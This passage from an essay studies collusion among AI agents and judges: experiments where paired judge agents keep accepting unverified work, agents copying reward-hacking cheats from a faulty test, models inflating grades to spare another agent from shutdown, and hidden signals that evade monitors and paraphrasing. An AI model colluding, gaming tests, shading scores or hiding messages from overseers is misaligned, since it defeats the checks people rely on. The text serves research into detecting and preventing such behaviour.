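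The reward favours accepting correct work, contrary to the rule. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether its partner's answer is right, and another 10 if its partner correctly judges its answer. If both answers are right, two acceptances earn each agent 20 points and two rejections earn nothing. In one opening episode, Bob correctly reported that a password checker refused valid passwords of exactly eight characters, but he and Alice each followed the rule and rejected the other's work, so both scored zero.

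Cahyono calls an episode collusive when both agents accept, and counts collusion as formed after two such episodes. Pairs that never received a reward had no collusive episodes in 150 episodes per model.

### Restarting the same pair

The agents keep a full transcript of everything they have done together. Cahyono saved each pair's transcript once collusion had formed, then restarted the pair from it many times, changing one thing each time. As in Tran and Yu's copied markets, any difference between two versions of a pair then comes from the change or from chance, not from how the pair began.

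The study used 45 saved histories, 15 from each of three smaller models, and 1,325 runs. It left out pairs that had not colluded within ten rewarded episodes. Those slower pairs might also have stopped colluding more easily, so the figures below may overstate how long collusion lasts.

| Change after collusion formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
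| The reward stops silently | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of later episodes, usually five per run, in which both agents accepted. In the third row, each episode opened with a notice that rewards had ended but the verification rules still applied. One DeepSeek agent noted in its reasoning that it should "still follow protocol", then accepted. GPT-6-Luna's drop to 56% could be due to chance, since the rate fell in only 8 of its 15 histories. With the instruction to maximize reward removed from its prompt, the rate was still 59%.

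The notice worked much better on another task. In a small pilot where GPT-6-Luna agents answered questions from a database, five pairs colluded in 12 of 25 episodes after a silent stop but in 1 of 25 after the notice.

Models might just repeat the most common verdict in their transcript. To test this, Cahyono cut the histories off before the first joint acceptance, when they consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries. The agents accepted in 88 of their first 90 verdicts, so the earlier rejections didn't keep them from accepting. This only partly rules out repetition, because the new rule, unlike the notice about rewards, gave the agents a reason to change their verdicts.

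### A penalty that left the pair ahead

The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted an answer without the complete log. If both answers are right, two agents that accept now earn 20 − 10 = 10 points each, and two that reject still earn nothing. An agent that switches to rejecting on its own avoids the penalty but loses the 10 points for a correct verdict, so its score stays the same. The penalty therefore removed each agent's own incentive to accept, but the pair still earned more by colluding.

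The penalty would have to exceed 20 points to make joint acceptance unprofitable, and it would have to be even larger if the operator missed some violations, which Cahyono's program did not. The experiment provides evidence against small penalties but little evidence about large ones.

The audit message told the agent that the log had never arrived and that accepting without it broke the rule, but added no points to the penalty. This explanation reduced GPT-6-Luna's collusion far more than the lost points did, with decreases in all 15 histories. Gemini's decrease was small enough to be due to chance.

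### Replacing one of the agents

To replace an agent, Cahyono erased its memory and left its partner's intact.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stopped: remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward stopped: newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues: collusion returns within five episodes | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The same, with both agents replaced | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

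After the reward stopped, the newcomer rejected everything, so the remaining agent got nothing back for its leniency. It still accepted most of the time. GPT-6-Luna accepted just as often when a notice told it that its partner was new. The earlier calculation about rotating judges assumed that a judge grants favours because it expects them to be returned. These agents' leniency no longer depended on that expectation, so rotation alone wouldn't have stopped it.

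When the reward continued, newcomers rejected at first, then learned from the points to accept. The remaining agent was already accepting, so the pair colluded again as soon as the newcomer started accepting too. With GPT-6-Luna, newcomers didn't clearly learn faster than agents in a fresh pair. Gemini newcomers did, accepting 49% of the time when paired with a colluder, compared with 22% for agents in a fresh pair.

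Cahyono also filled the empty seat with an agent running a different model. Collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs, or 77%. The average for newcomers of the same model was 79%, counting the three models equally, so mixing models made almost no difference overall. The choice of newcomer did matter, though. When the remaining agent was GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned in 12 of 15 runs with a DeepSeek newcomer and in 6 of 15 with a Gemini one, mostly because DeepSeek agents start accepting sooner whoever their partner is.

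If an operator replaced AI judges one at a time, each new judge would be paired with one that already ignores the rule. Replacing both at once avoids this, though with DeepSeek it would have delayed the problem by only a few episodes.

### How much memory has to go

Cahyono next erased single parts of both agents' memory after a silent stop to the reward.

| Erased from both agents | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
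|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Past messages | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No partial deletion worked on all three models, and none had a real effect on DeepSeek. Private notes mattered little, although an investigator might expect to find a plan there.

Some pairs had made their arrangement explicit, as when one Gemini agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". After Cahyono erased the past messages, the five Gemini pairs with such an agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, while the ten pairs without one colluded in 11 of 50. The agents had probably restated the agreement elsewhere, for example in their reasons for earlier verdicts. If so, an operator who deleted the messages would lose the clearest evidence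 of the agreement without ending its effect.

Limiting memory may work as well as erasing it. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Agents that remembered five episodes colluded for three more episodes, then stopped as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Agents with full memory were still colluding ten episodes later. For this model, collusion seems to depend on remembering acceptances that earned points.

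Both remedies have drawbacks. A judge without a memory of its past cases may read an ambiguous term differently than it did last month, and so settle the same question differently. Cahyono's agents reread an entire transcript every time, but many commercial agents keep summaries or look up old notes, and habits might persist differently in those agents.

### Repairing the channel

The most direct remedy was to make the rule possible to follow, which didn't require anyone to detect a violation first. Cahyono told pairs that had already colluded that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs, and at the same time made Bob's work faulty for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with erased memories accepted none.

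These numbers aren't comparable with the collusion rates in the tables. Agents are allowed to accept good work once a full log arrives, so Cahyono could count only the faults that got through. No group of colluders saw the same faults through the short channel, so it is unclear how many the repair prevented, though perhaps not many. In another GPT-6-Luna pilot, Bob admitted to Alice that two of his tests had failed and asked for a favour in return for an earlier acceptance. Colluding agents accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 episodes. The repair does establish that agents used to accepting summaries will still read a full log and act on it.

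Before putting judges to work, a market operator could run a few fresh ones on questions with known answers to check whether they can follow the settlement rule and still reach the right verdict. Suppose the rule requires the official text of an agreement, but the text is behind a paywall. Judges who obey the rule will refuse to settle any market it covers, while judges who are scored on correct settlements will learn to rely on news summaries.

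### Collusion or common sense

Rejecting correct work is also a false verdict, and these agents could get most verdicts right only by accepting good summaries. Cahyono agrees, and calls the start of the behaviour a reasonable adaptation to an impossible rule. But Cahyono objects to its persistence, and finds it harder to excuse agents that keep accepting after the reward has stopped and with a new partner.

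The agents' honesty supports the milder reading. In one pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if they honestly answered "no". Colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, and they answered "no" all 60 times. When Cahyono replaced the impossible rule with one that required a single line of test output, the agents followed it.

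By the definitions given at the start, "collusion" fits the agents' early behavior better than their later behavior. While the reward lasted, both agents broke a rule and gained from it. After it stopped, they gained nothing, so "habit" is a more accurate word. It is also hard to name a victim when the accepted work was correct. The behavior still damages the check, because anyone who could write a convincing summary would now get false work approved.

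The reward in this game also made the agents more trustworthy than many real judges would be, because they earned points for correct verdicts and lost points for passing bad work. Two agents that gain from each other's high grades, whether deserved or not, would have a reason to pass bad work, and the 2 acceptances in 27 don't show how they would behave. Cahyono tried to extend the design to pricing, but sellers with erased memories didn't return to competitive prices, so there was no honest baseline for comparison.

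### Cheating copied from a shared record

Cahyono's newcomers never picked up the habit just from talking to a colluder. A written record of accepted work can spread a habit much faster. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each with its design and predictions fixed in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the faulty test. When working alone, 7% of agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated.

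Agents in teams could open a file with their teammates' previous code, which a program had labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted zero, one or three accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
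| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row seems to come from one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In an earlier experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that sentence without seeing a teammate's work, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't given the sentence.

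Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the file included a label saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat used it anyway. Agents probably treat an acceptance label as permission and the code as instructions, so rejecting a cheat removes the permission but leaves the instructions in place. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the file stops the copying, which nobody has yet done.

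As in Cahyono's study, the habit of cheating carried over mostly through an agent's full history and only a little through its notes. When given a new problem and an empty file, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

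Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test before the cheat had any label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same message came after the shared file already showed the cheat as accepted. A warning written in the file itself had no effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated every round. None of the code was labelled. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated. Three rounds later, this had risen to 30%, or to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

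The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That result doesn't show that all of its developer's models are safe. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. In their tests, cheating could persist through a chain of agents after the one that introduced it had left. Separate reviewer agents blocked most cheats but also rejected some honest work.

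Vaid's tasks all involved code with one faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model. Outside the laboratory, an OpenAI agent used the same kind of reasoning during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

An agent that copies another's cheat isn't colluding, since it gives nothing in return. But AI judges that consult a file of past settlements could pick up a shortcut the same way. If one judge settles a market from an unverified news report and the file lists the verdict as final, other judges may treat that verdict as a precedent. Keeping verdicts out of the file until the appeal period ends would follow Vaid's advice to label work as accepted only after a second, hidden check.

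### Drexler's conditions for avoiding collusion

These experiments bear on an older argument in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report considers how people could use question-answering systems that are far smarter than humans and might be deceptive. An obvious answer is to have the systems check one another, and the standard objection is that they would collude. Drexler replied that collusion is fragile and that designers can "readily" avoid it by choosing the right conditions. The report lists five conditions that disrupt collusion.

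| Condition that disrupts collusion | Cahyono's pairs | Vaid's teams and networks |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors | No, only two | Yes, up to 256 |
| Collusion fails unless everyone joins | Yes, both must accept | No, each cheat works alone |
| Different histories, adversarial objectives | Different histories after a replacement, same objective | Same objective |
| One-off decisions that others mostly can't see | Only when both memories are erased | No, agents see each other's code |
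| Actors don't share knowledge of the situation | No, both know that their roles are identical | Not varied |

The condition about one-off decisions has the best support. Drexler proposes giving each question to a fixed copy of a system that remembers nothing, so that every decision is "history-blind". Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in all 45 of Cahyono's histories. But when the reward continued, the pairs built up new histories and colluded again within five episodes in 21 of 45 runs. A judge would therefore have to start fresh on every case, as Drexler proposes, rather than be reset once.

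Diversity did worse, at least in the form that is easiest to buy. Collusion returned even when a different company's model filled the empty seat. But Drexler's condition also includes adversarial objectives, and Cahyono's newcomers earned points in the same way as their partners. A closer test would add a third agent that earns points only by exposing acceptances without a log. Drexler relies on such critics, any one of which could break up the collusion, and neither study included one.

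The number of agents seems to matter only when collusion needs all of them. In the pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, five sellers struggled to keep prices high because any one of them could undercut the rest. In Vaid's networks, an agent could cheat successfully whatever the other 255 did. Group size didn't cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 with an empty file. For AI judges, the effect of adding more depends on the voting rule. A false verdict is hard to arrange if all ten judges must agree to it, but if one judge is enough, each added judge makes it easier.

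*AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's 2025 restatement of the argument, adds limited communication to the conditions that disrupt collusion. But in Cahyono's game, the agents began to break the rule because of the 200-character limit, and lifting that limit was the best remedy. So limiting what judges can say to each other should help only if each can still get all the evidence it needs elsewhere.

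Some critics doubt that any such design would hold against systems much smarter than people. Those systems might not need memory or messages to collude, because each could work out how the others reason and cooperate on the assumption that they will do the same. Drexler answers that systems this capable would also recognize that some of the others are adversaries with different roles, and that joining a deception is risky. Experiments with small models can't settle the dispute. Cahyono's agents colluded only when they had a record of past rewards, but the critics expect stronger systems to outgrow that kind of dependence.

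Starting every judge without memory also does not prevent the mistakes that copies of one model share, and a judge may still favour the work of related models.

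## Contests and evaluations scored by AI judges

A judge that favours related models can distort a contest. Contestants can also distort it, even when a fixed formula does all the scoring. A team of programmers showed this long before language models existed.

### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma tournament

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two programs play many rounds, and in each round both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a tournament, every program plays every other program, and the one with the highest total score wins. A simple program called tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won two tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

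Researchers recreated those tournaments in 2004 and let each entrant submit several programs. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* how their group at Southampton entered four teams of 28. The programs couldn't exchange messages, so each opened every match with a fixed sequence of moves that its teammates would recognize. An ordinary member that recognized its team's leader then kept cooperating while the leader defected. Ordinary members always defected against outsiders. The University of Southampton (2004) announced this as a way for programs to "recognise and collude".

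Suppose ten programs play matches of 200 rounds. If all ten always cooperate, each scores 9 × 600 = 5,400. Now suppose five of them form a team and the other five play tit-for-tat. The table leaves out the opening signals.

| | Against the leader | Against ordinary members | Against outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | – | 4 × 1,000 | 5 × 600 | 7,000 |
| Ordinary member | 0 | 3 × 600 | 5 × 204 | 2,820 |
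| Outsider | 600 | 4 × 199 | 4 × 600 | 3,796 |

The leader wins easily, although the team's five programs average 3,656 points, less than the outsiders' average. Programs are ranked only by their individual totals, so the team loses nothing when its ordinary members sacrifice their points. These members also lower the outsiders' scores by defecting against them.

Ranking entrants by their average score would have defeated the team in this example, but probably not in the real tournament, where the organizers added noise that occasionally reversed a program's move. One accidental defection can make two tit-for-tat programs retaliate against each other, while teammates that recognize each other keep cooperating. Rogers and colleagues simulated a team of five against 18 standard programs, with errors in one move in ten. The leader averaged 2.57 points a round, the ordinary members about 2.29,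 and the best outsider 2.22. The leader's strategy against outsiders was tit-for-tat, which came sixth when the 18 programs played without a team. In the real tournament, a Southampton leader beat the best rival program by 13%.

The organizers limited each institution to 20 programs in the 2005 tournament. Southampton won the noisy event again, by 5%, and other researchers had copied the idea. Rogers and colleagues also simulated a format that repeatedly eliminates the program with the lowest running total, which should remove the ordinary members who sacrifice themselves. With noise, this format removed outsiders instead, and a team of three won every time, compared with 86% of the time under the normal rules.

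This was collusion under a definition based on harm to others, but not under one that requires breaking the rules, because the rules invited multiple entries. The same approach could work in any contest where entrants affect each other's scores and the organizers can't tell or don't ask who owns each entrant.

### Buying a stake in a contestant

Delphi now uses AI judges to settle questions about the outside world, but it began as a contest between AI models. In the version Gensyn launched on a test network in December 2025, people bought stakes in open-source models while a judge model scored the models' answers over several rounds. A formula adjusted each model's price after every trade. Gensyn's *What is Delphi?* explains that the judge followed a scoring prompt with criteria such as correctness and quality of explanations, and that rewards went to "backers, entrants, and top prompters".

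At launch, people could trade but couldn't yet enter models or create markets, according to Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*. The table shows who could have gained from a biased judge if the full design had run with real money instead of test tokens.

| Participant | Gain from a biased score | How they could exploit or cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Backer | A payout if the model wins | Buy the model that the judge tends to favour |
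| Entrant | A reward for the winning model | Choose or train a model to suit the judge |
| Prompt writer | A reward for the best prompt | Ask for the style that the judge prefers |
| Market creator | A share of the market's revenue | Pick the criteria and the eligible models |
| Judge's developer | Publicity if its own models win | Train the judge |

Gensyn also planned to let outsiders rerun the scoring. As with Delphi's current receipts, this would not reveal a biased judge.

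### Do judges favour their own answers?

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may be the best. Researchers need an independent measure of quality to tell which.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, including their own, and compared their rankings with those of outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even models whose answers rarely came first. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for answer order and generous scoring, and it remained for seven of the eight models when they had no scoring guidelines.

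This comparison still does not distinguish favouritism from ignorance. A model that wrongly believes a drug is safe will say so in its answer and then approve that answer when judging, but it would also approve the same mistake in anyone else's answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate self-preference from ordinary judging errors. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to choose its own wrong answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

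| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the original methods, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. One of the four studies, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), had used three outside models to measure quality and found that a judge's writing style and late-stage training affect its bias. Some of the larger models remained substantially biased under the new control, although the two large figures in the table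 come from only 50 to 58 questions each. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce bias, and it seemed to make the Qwen models more biased.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and for others', but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. The judges differed considerably, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges.

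These results suggest that some judges show self-preference, but much less than early studies implied. An organizer would have to test the particular judge for it. The cause doesn't matter to an AI contestant with money at stake, because a judge that makes the same mistakes is as useful to it as one that recognizes its writing.

### Judges from the same family

An organizer can easily stop a model from judging its own answers, but it is harder to keep it from judging those of related models, such as another size of Llama. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four judges from four model families compared answers by models from the same families, though no judge saw its own answers. Each judge compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders of presentation, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

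A judge may support its own family's answers more often than others' because those answers are popular with all judges, so the difference between the two rates is a misleading measure of bias. The Qwen judge supported Qwen answers 62% of the time and other families' answers 46% of the time on average, but Qwen's answers were popular with every judge, so bias may not explain the whole 16-point gap. The Yi judge supported Yi's answers and the others almost equally, but it may still be biased, because Yi's answers were unpopular with every other judge. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how often different judges supported the same candidate.

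| Candidate | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The differences average 6.7 points. They didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human ratings of the same answers, although the two human raters agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity seems to explain much of the effect. The judge gave each word or word fragment in a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave one in an unrelated model's answer. Controlling for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%.

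All four families date from 2024, and newer judges may behave differently. The order of the answers affected these judges' choices even more than family did. Swapping the two answers changed the winner they picked in 55.4% of cases.

A contestant can also be related to a judge through training. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, which may later judge the trained model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) tests whether this biases the judge. Three models each answered the same prompts, and the researchers trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The students started from models without instruction training, so that they wouldn't already have learned from another model's answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students in pairs. The paper uses the term "preference leakage" for a judge rating its own student higher than the other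 judges do.

A small bias can decide a contest between well-matched models. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge comes from the same family as one of them and favors it, so that model wins 56.7% of the comparisons instead of 50%. If the questions are independent, its chance of winning more than half of them rises from 55% with 10 questions to 89% with 100 and over 99.9% with 1,000, because more questions reduce the role of luck. In a 100-question contest, a bettor who knew about the bias could pay 50 cents for a share in the favored model worth about 90 cents.

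### Raising scores to protect another agent

Judges may also change a score because of its consequences for the contestant. Potter and colleagues reported in 2026 that language models sometimes inflate another agent's grade when a low one would lead to its shutdown. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* is an independent replication with five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In one test, a model scores 20 of another agent's outputs, all designed to fail, against a benchmark. The model is told that the agent will be retired if its score is too low. In another test, the model grades a year of financial results that deserve a C, a grade that triggers a shutdown. The model is also told how well it has worked with the other agent in the past, as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

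*Peer Preservation in LLMs* found that the models biased their evaluations in the other agent's favour, usually more so when the two had worked well together. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also tested behaviours other than grading, and across all of them, the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash. Another language model extracted the scores from the transcripts, which adds some uncertainty.

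The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI agent. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems and suggests a more general reluctance to cause harm. That reluctance is still a problem for a contest, because the score depends on its consequences as well as the work. An organizer could avoid giving the judge a reason for leniency by not telling it what a low score leads to or about its past interactions with the contestant.

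### A bias that contestants can exploit

A judge can find a familiar style more convincing without any agreement with the contestant, who may not know about the preference. The Southampton programs, by contrast, followed a plan that one group had written for all of them, and their opening moves served only to let them recognize one another.

A contestant who discovers a judge's preference can exploit it without the judge's cooperation. It could enter a model from the judge's family, train its own model on the judge's answers, or have a copy of the judge rewrite each answer before submission. The last option might cost only a few dollars. None of these steps involves contact with the judge, so a search for secret messages would not detect them.

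An organizer could look for the cause of a contestant's suspicious advantage by having an unrelated model rewrite all the answers in one style. If the contestant's lead disappears while human readers still consider the answers equally good, the judge was probably responding to style. The organizer could also use a copy of the judge that has never dealt with the contestant, which would end an exchange of favours that depends on memory but not a preference for a style. Neither test would show whether the contestant exploited the bias on purpose. The organizer could replace the judge without knowing this, but would need to know it to justify disqualifying the contestant.

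### Agents that vote on each other

Some systems let the participants judge one another. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, ranks contributions by votes, and contributors earn points called karma from those votes. On February 5, a post titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels" proposed that a group of agents upvote each other's posts and use the karma to launch a shared crypto token. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the post drew hundreds of comments within days and has apparently since been taken down.

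It isn't clear that an AI agent came up with the idea. Addleshaw Goddard treats the post's author as an agent but gives no evidence, and the text alone can't show who had the idea, because a person can tell an agent what to post. The same doubt applies to the comments. The firm also doesn't report that any agents went on to trade votes. The post therefore shows only that someone publicly proposed explicit collusion.

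The post called the plan a "Nash equilibrium", meaning that no member could do better by changing its behaviour alone. This is true only in a weak sense. If voting has no downside, an agent does equally well whether or not it upvotes the others, so a member could collect votes and give none. If the agents compete for places in a ranking, each vote for another member slightly hurts the voter. To prevent members from withholding votes, the group would need to see who voted and exclude those who didn't. One person with 20 accounts wouldn't have this problem, and neither did Southampton, which controlled the programs it sacrificed.

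A group of agents that all upvote each other would be easy to notice if it voted openly. Twenty such agents would form 190 mutual pairs, while 20 honest agents that each upvote 2% of all other agents at random would form less than one on average. But honest agents that run on the same model might like similar posts, so an operator should compare a suspected group with other agents running on that model.

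### Hidden names, unrelated judges and human checks

The simplest remedy is to hide which model wrote each answer. This works against bias caused by labels, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports in both directions, but it does little about bias that comes from the text. In the medical study, telling the judges who had written each answer reduced their self-preference by only about 8%.

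Choosing unrelated judges addresses more of the problem. For each pair of contestants, an organizer can leave out judges from either one's model family, which would leave two of the four judges in a panel like that of Awuni and colleagues. A mixed panel that includes every family is a weaker remedy. The judge related to each contestant has a quarter of the vote, so the average advantage falls from 6.7 points to about 1.7, and a newcomer from a fifth family gets no advantage. For comparison, neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, were typically 1.09 points apart. Unrelated judges can still share mistakes, and an organizer can't tell from a company name whose answers a model was trained on.

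Human readers can check the judge on a sample of the answers. Detecting a bias of 6.7 points takes roughly 870 comparisons if people and the judge choose independently, and fewer if they often agree. At five minutes each, 870 comparisons take about 73 hours. People also disagree about quality, as raters did in a third of cases in the study by Awuni and colleagues. A sample can therefore reveal a consistent bias but can't settle every close result.

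| Remedy | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the contestants' names | Bias from labels | Familiar style and shared mistakes |
| Use judges from other families | Most family preference | Models trained on the judge's answers |
| Check a sample with people | Biases large enough to show in the sample | Small biases and questions of taste |
| Score against later events | Preference for a style or family | False settlements and short-term luck |

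### Foresight Arena and later events

The last remedy in the table scores answers without a judge's opinion. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest in which AI agents forecast Polymarket questions, about seven per round. As in UMA's votes, agents submit their probabilities in scrambled form and reveal them after the deadline. Once the markets have settled, a program calculates each agent's Brier score, the squared error of its forecasts.

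This score rewards honest forecasts. If an agent believes an event has probability q but reports p, its expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. The contest also calculates an Alpha score, the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the market price is 60%, the agent says 80% and the event happens, the market scores 0.16, the agent scores 0.04 and its Alpha is 0.12.

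Five language models each made about 350 forecasts over 50 rounds between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average Alpha at 0.0049, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.0041 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.0034. None of the five was significantly better than the market. The standard error was 0.0036, so confirming an advantage as small as Claude's would take about 170 rounds, or roughly a year at the same pace. Ranking the top three reliably would probably take much longer, whereas an LLM judge can score hundreds of answers in an afternoon.

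The contest also shares some weaknesses with the 2004 tournament. Anyone with an Ethereum address can enter, and submission limits apply per agent, not per owner. Suppose someone enters 20 agents that on average only match the market, with independent errors as large as Claude's. The luckiest agent's expected Alpha after 50 rounds would be about 0.007, higher than Claude's. The other 19 records would stay public, but a buyer who saw only the best one wouldn't know that the same person owned the rest.

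An owner could also make the market's forecast look worse. Alpha depends on the price at the forecasting deadline, so pushing the price the wrong way at that moment raises the Alpha of every agent in the round. The ranking wouldn't change, but more agents would appear to beat the market. As with the Bitcoin contract, using an average price would make this harder.

### Who settles the events

Foresight Arena takes its results from the blockchain contract that records Polymarket's settlements. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "trustless" because the contest's organizers can't alter a result, but they acknowledge that the contest depends on the security of Polymarket's own process. For the most disputed questions, the verdict recorded in the contract comes from UMA's token holders, who may have bets on the answer.

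One false verdict can matter when the scores are this close. On a question like the one about the Ukraine minerals deal, where the correct answer was No and the price of Yes was 9%, one agent might give Yes a 2% chance and another 30%. If the voters settle it as Yes, the second agent gains 0.56 points on the first compared with a correct settlement. Averaged over 350 forecasts, that gain is 0.0016 points, twice the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2.

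The owner of the second agent would then have a reason to want a false verdict, even without a bet. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect buyers of AI agents to rely on such track records, which would make a high rank commercially valuable. For now, the money in the markets is probably a much stronger motive. But an owner who had also bet on the answer the agent favoured would gain both winnings and a better rank from a false settlement, and could try to bring it about by voting with UMA tokens or planting evidence.

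If the contest left out disputed questions, an owner could remove a bad forecast by disputing the correct answer, at the cost of a $750 bond. It would be safer to have people with no bets and no agents in the contest decide the disputed questions for scoring. If about 1% of questions are disputed, as in Nechepurenko's earlier count of Polymarket answers, they would review only three or four of the 350.

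## Hidden signals between agents, and what detectors find

The Southampton programs recognized their teammates by a fixed series of opening moves. Language models could coordinate in a similar way by hiding signals in ordinary prose. These signals would be harder to spot because there are many natural ways to write any sentence.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) calls this secret collusion and explains why agents might drift into it. Suppose an agent earns 10 points by behaving normally and 15 by colluding, and loses 20 if a monitor catches it. If the monitor always catches open collusion, an agent that colludes openly ends up with −5 points and would do better by behaving normally. If the agent hides its messages and the monitor catches it with probability p, it expects 15 − 20p points, which is more than the 10 from behaving normally whenever p is below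 25%.

Training that rewards results and penalizes visible rule-breaking could lead an agent to hide messages even if it has no intention to deceive. *Hidden in Plain Text* reports that hidden messages can arise indirectly from such pressure. Motwani and colleagues found that the models of 2024 had only a limited ability to do this, though GPT-4 did much better than earlier ones. Current models are probably more capable.

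A common countermeasure is to have another model paraphrase each message before delivering it. Motwani and colleagues consider this insufficient. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the content, and the choice of content can carry a signal too. Paraphrasing also often makes the agents worse at their task.

### One bit is enough

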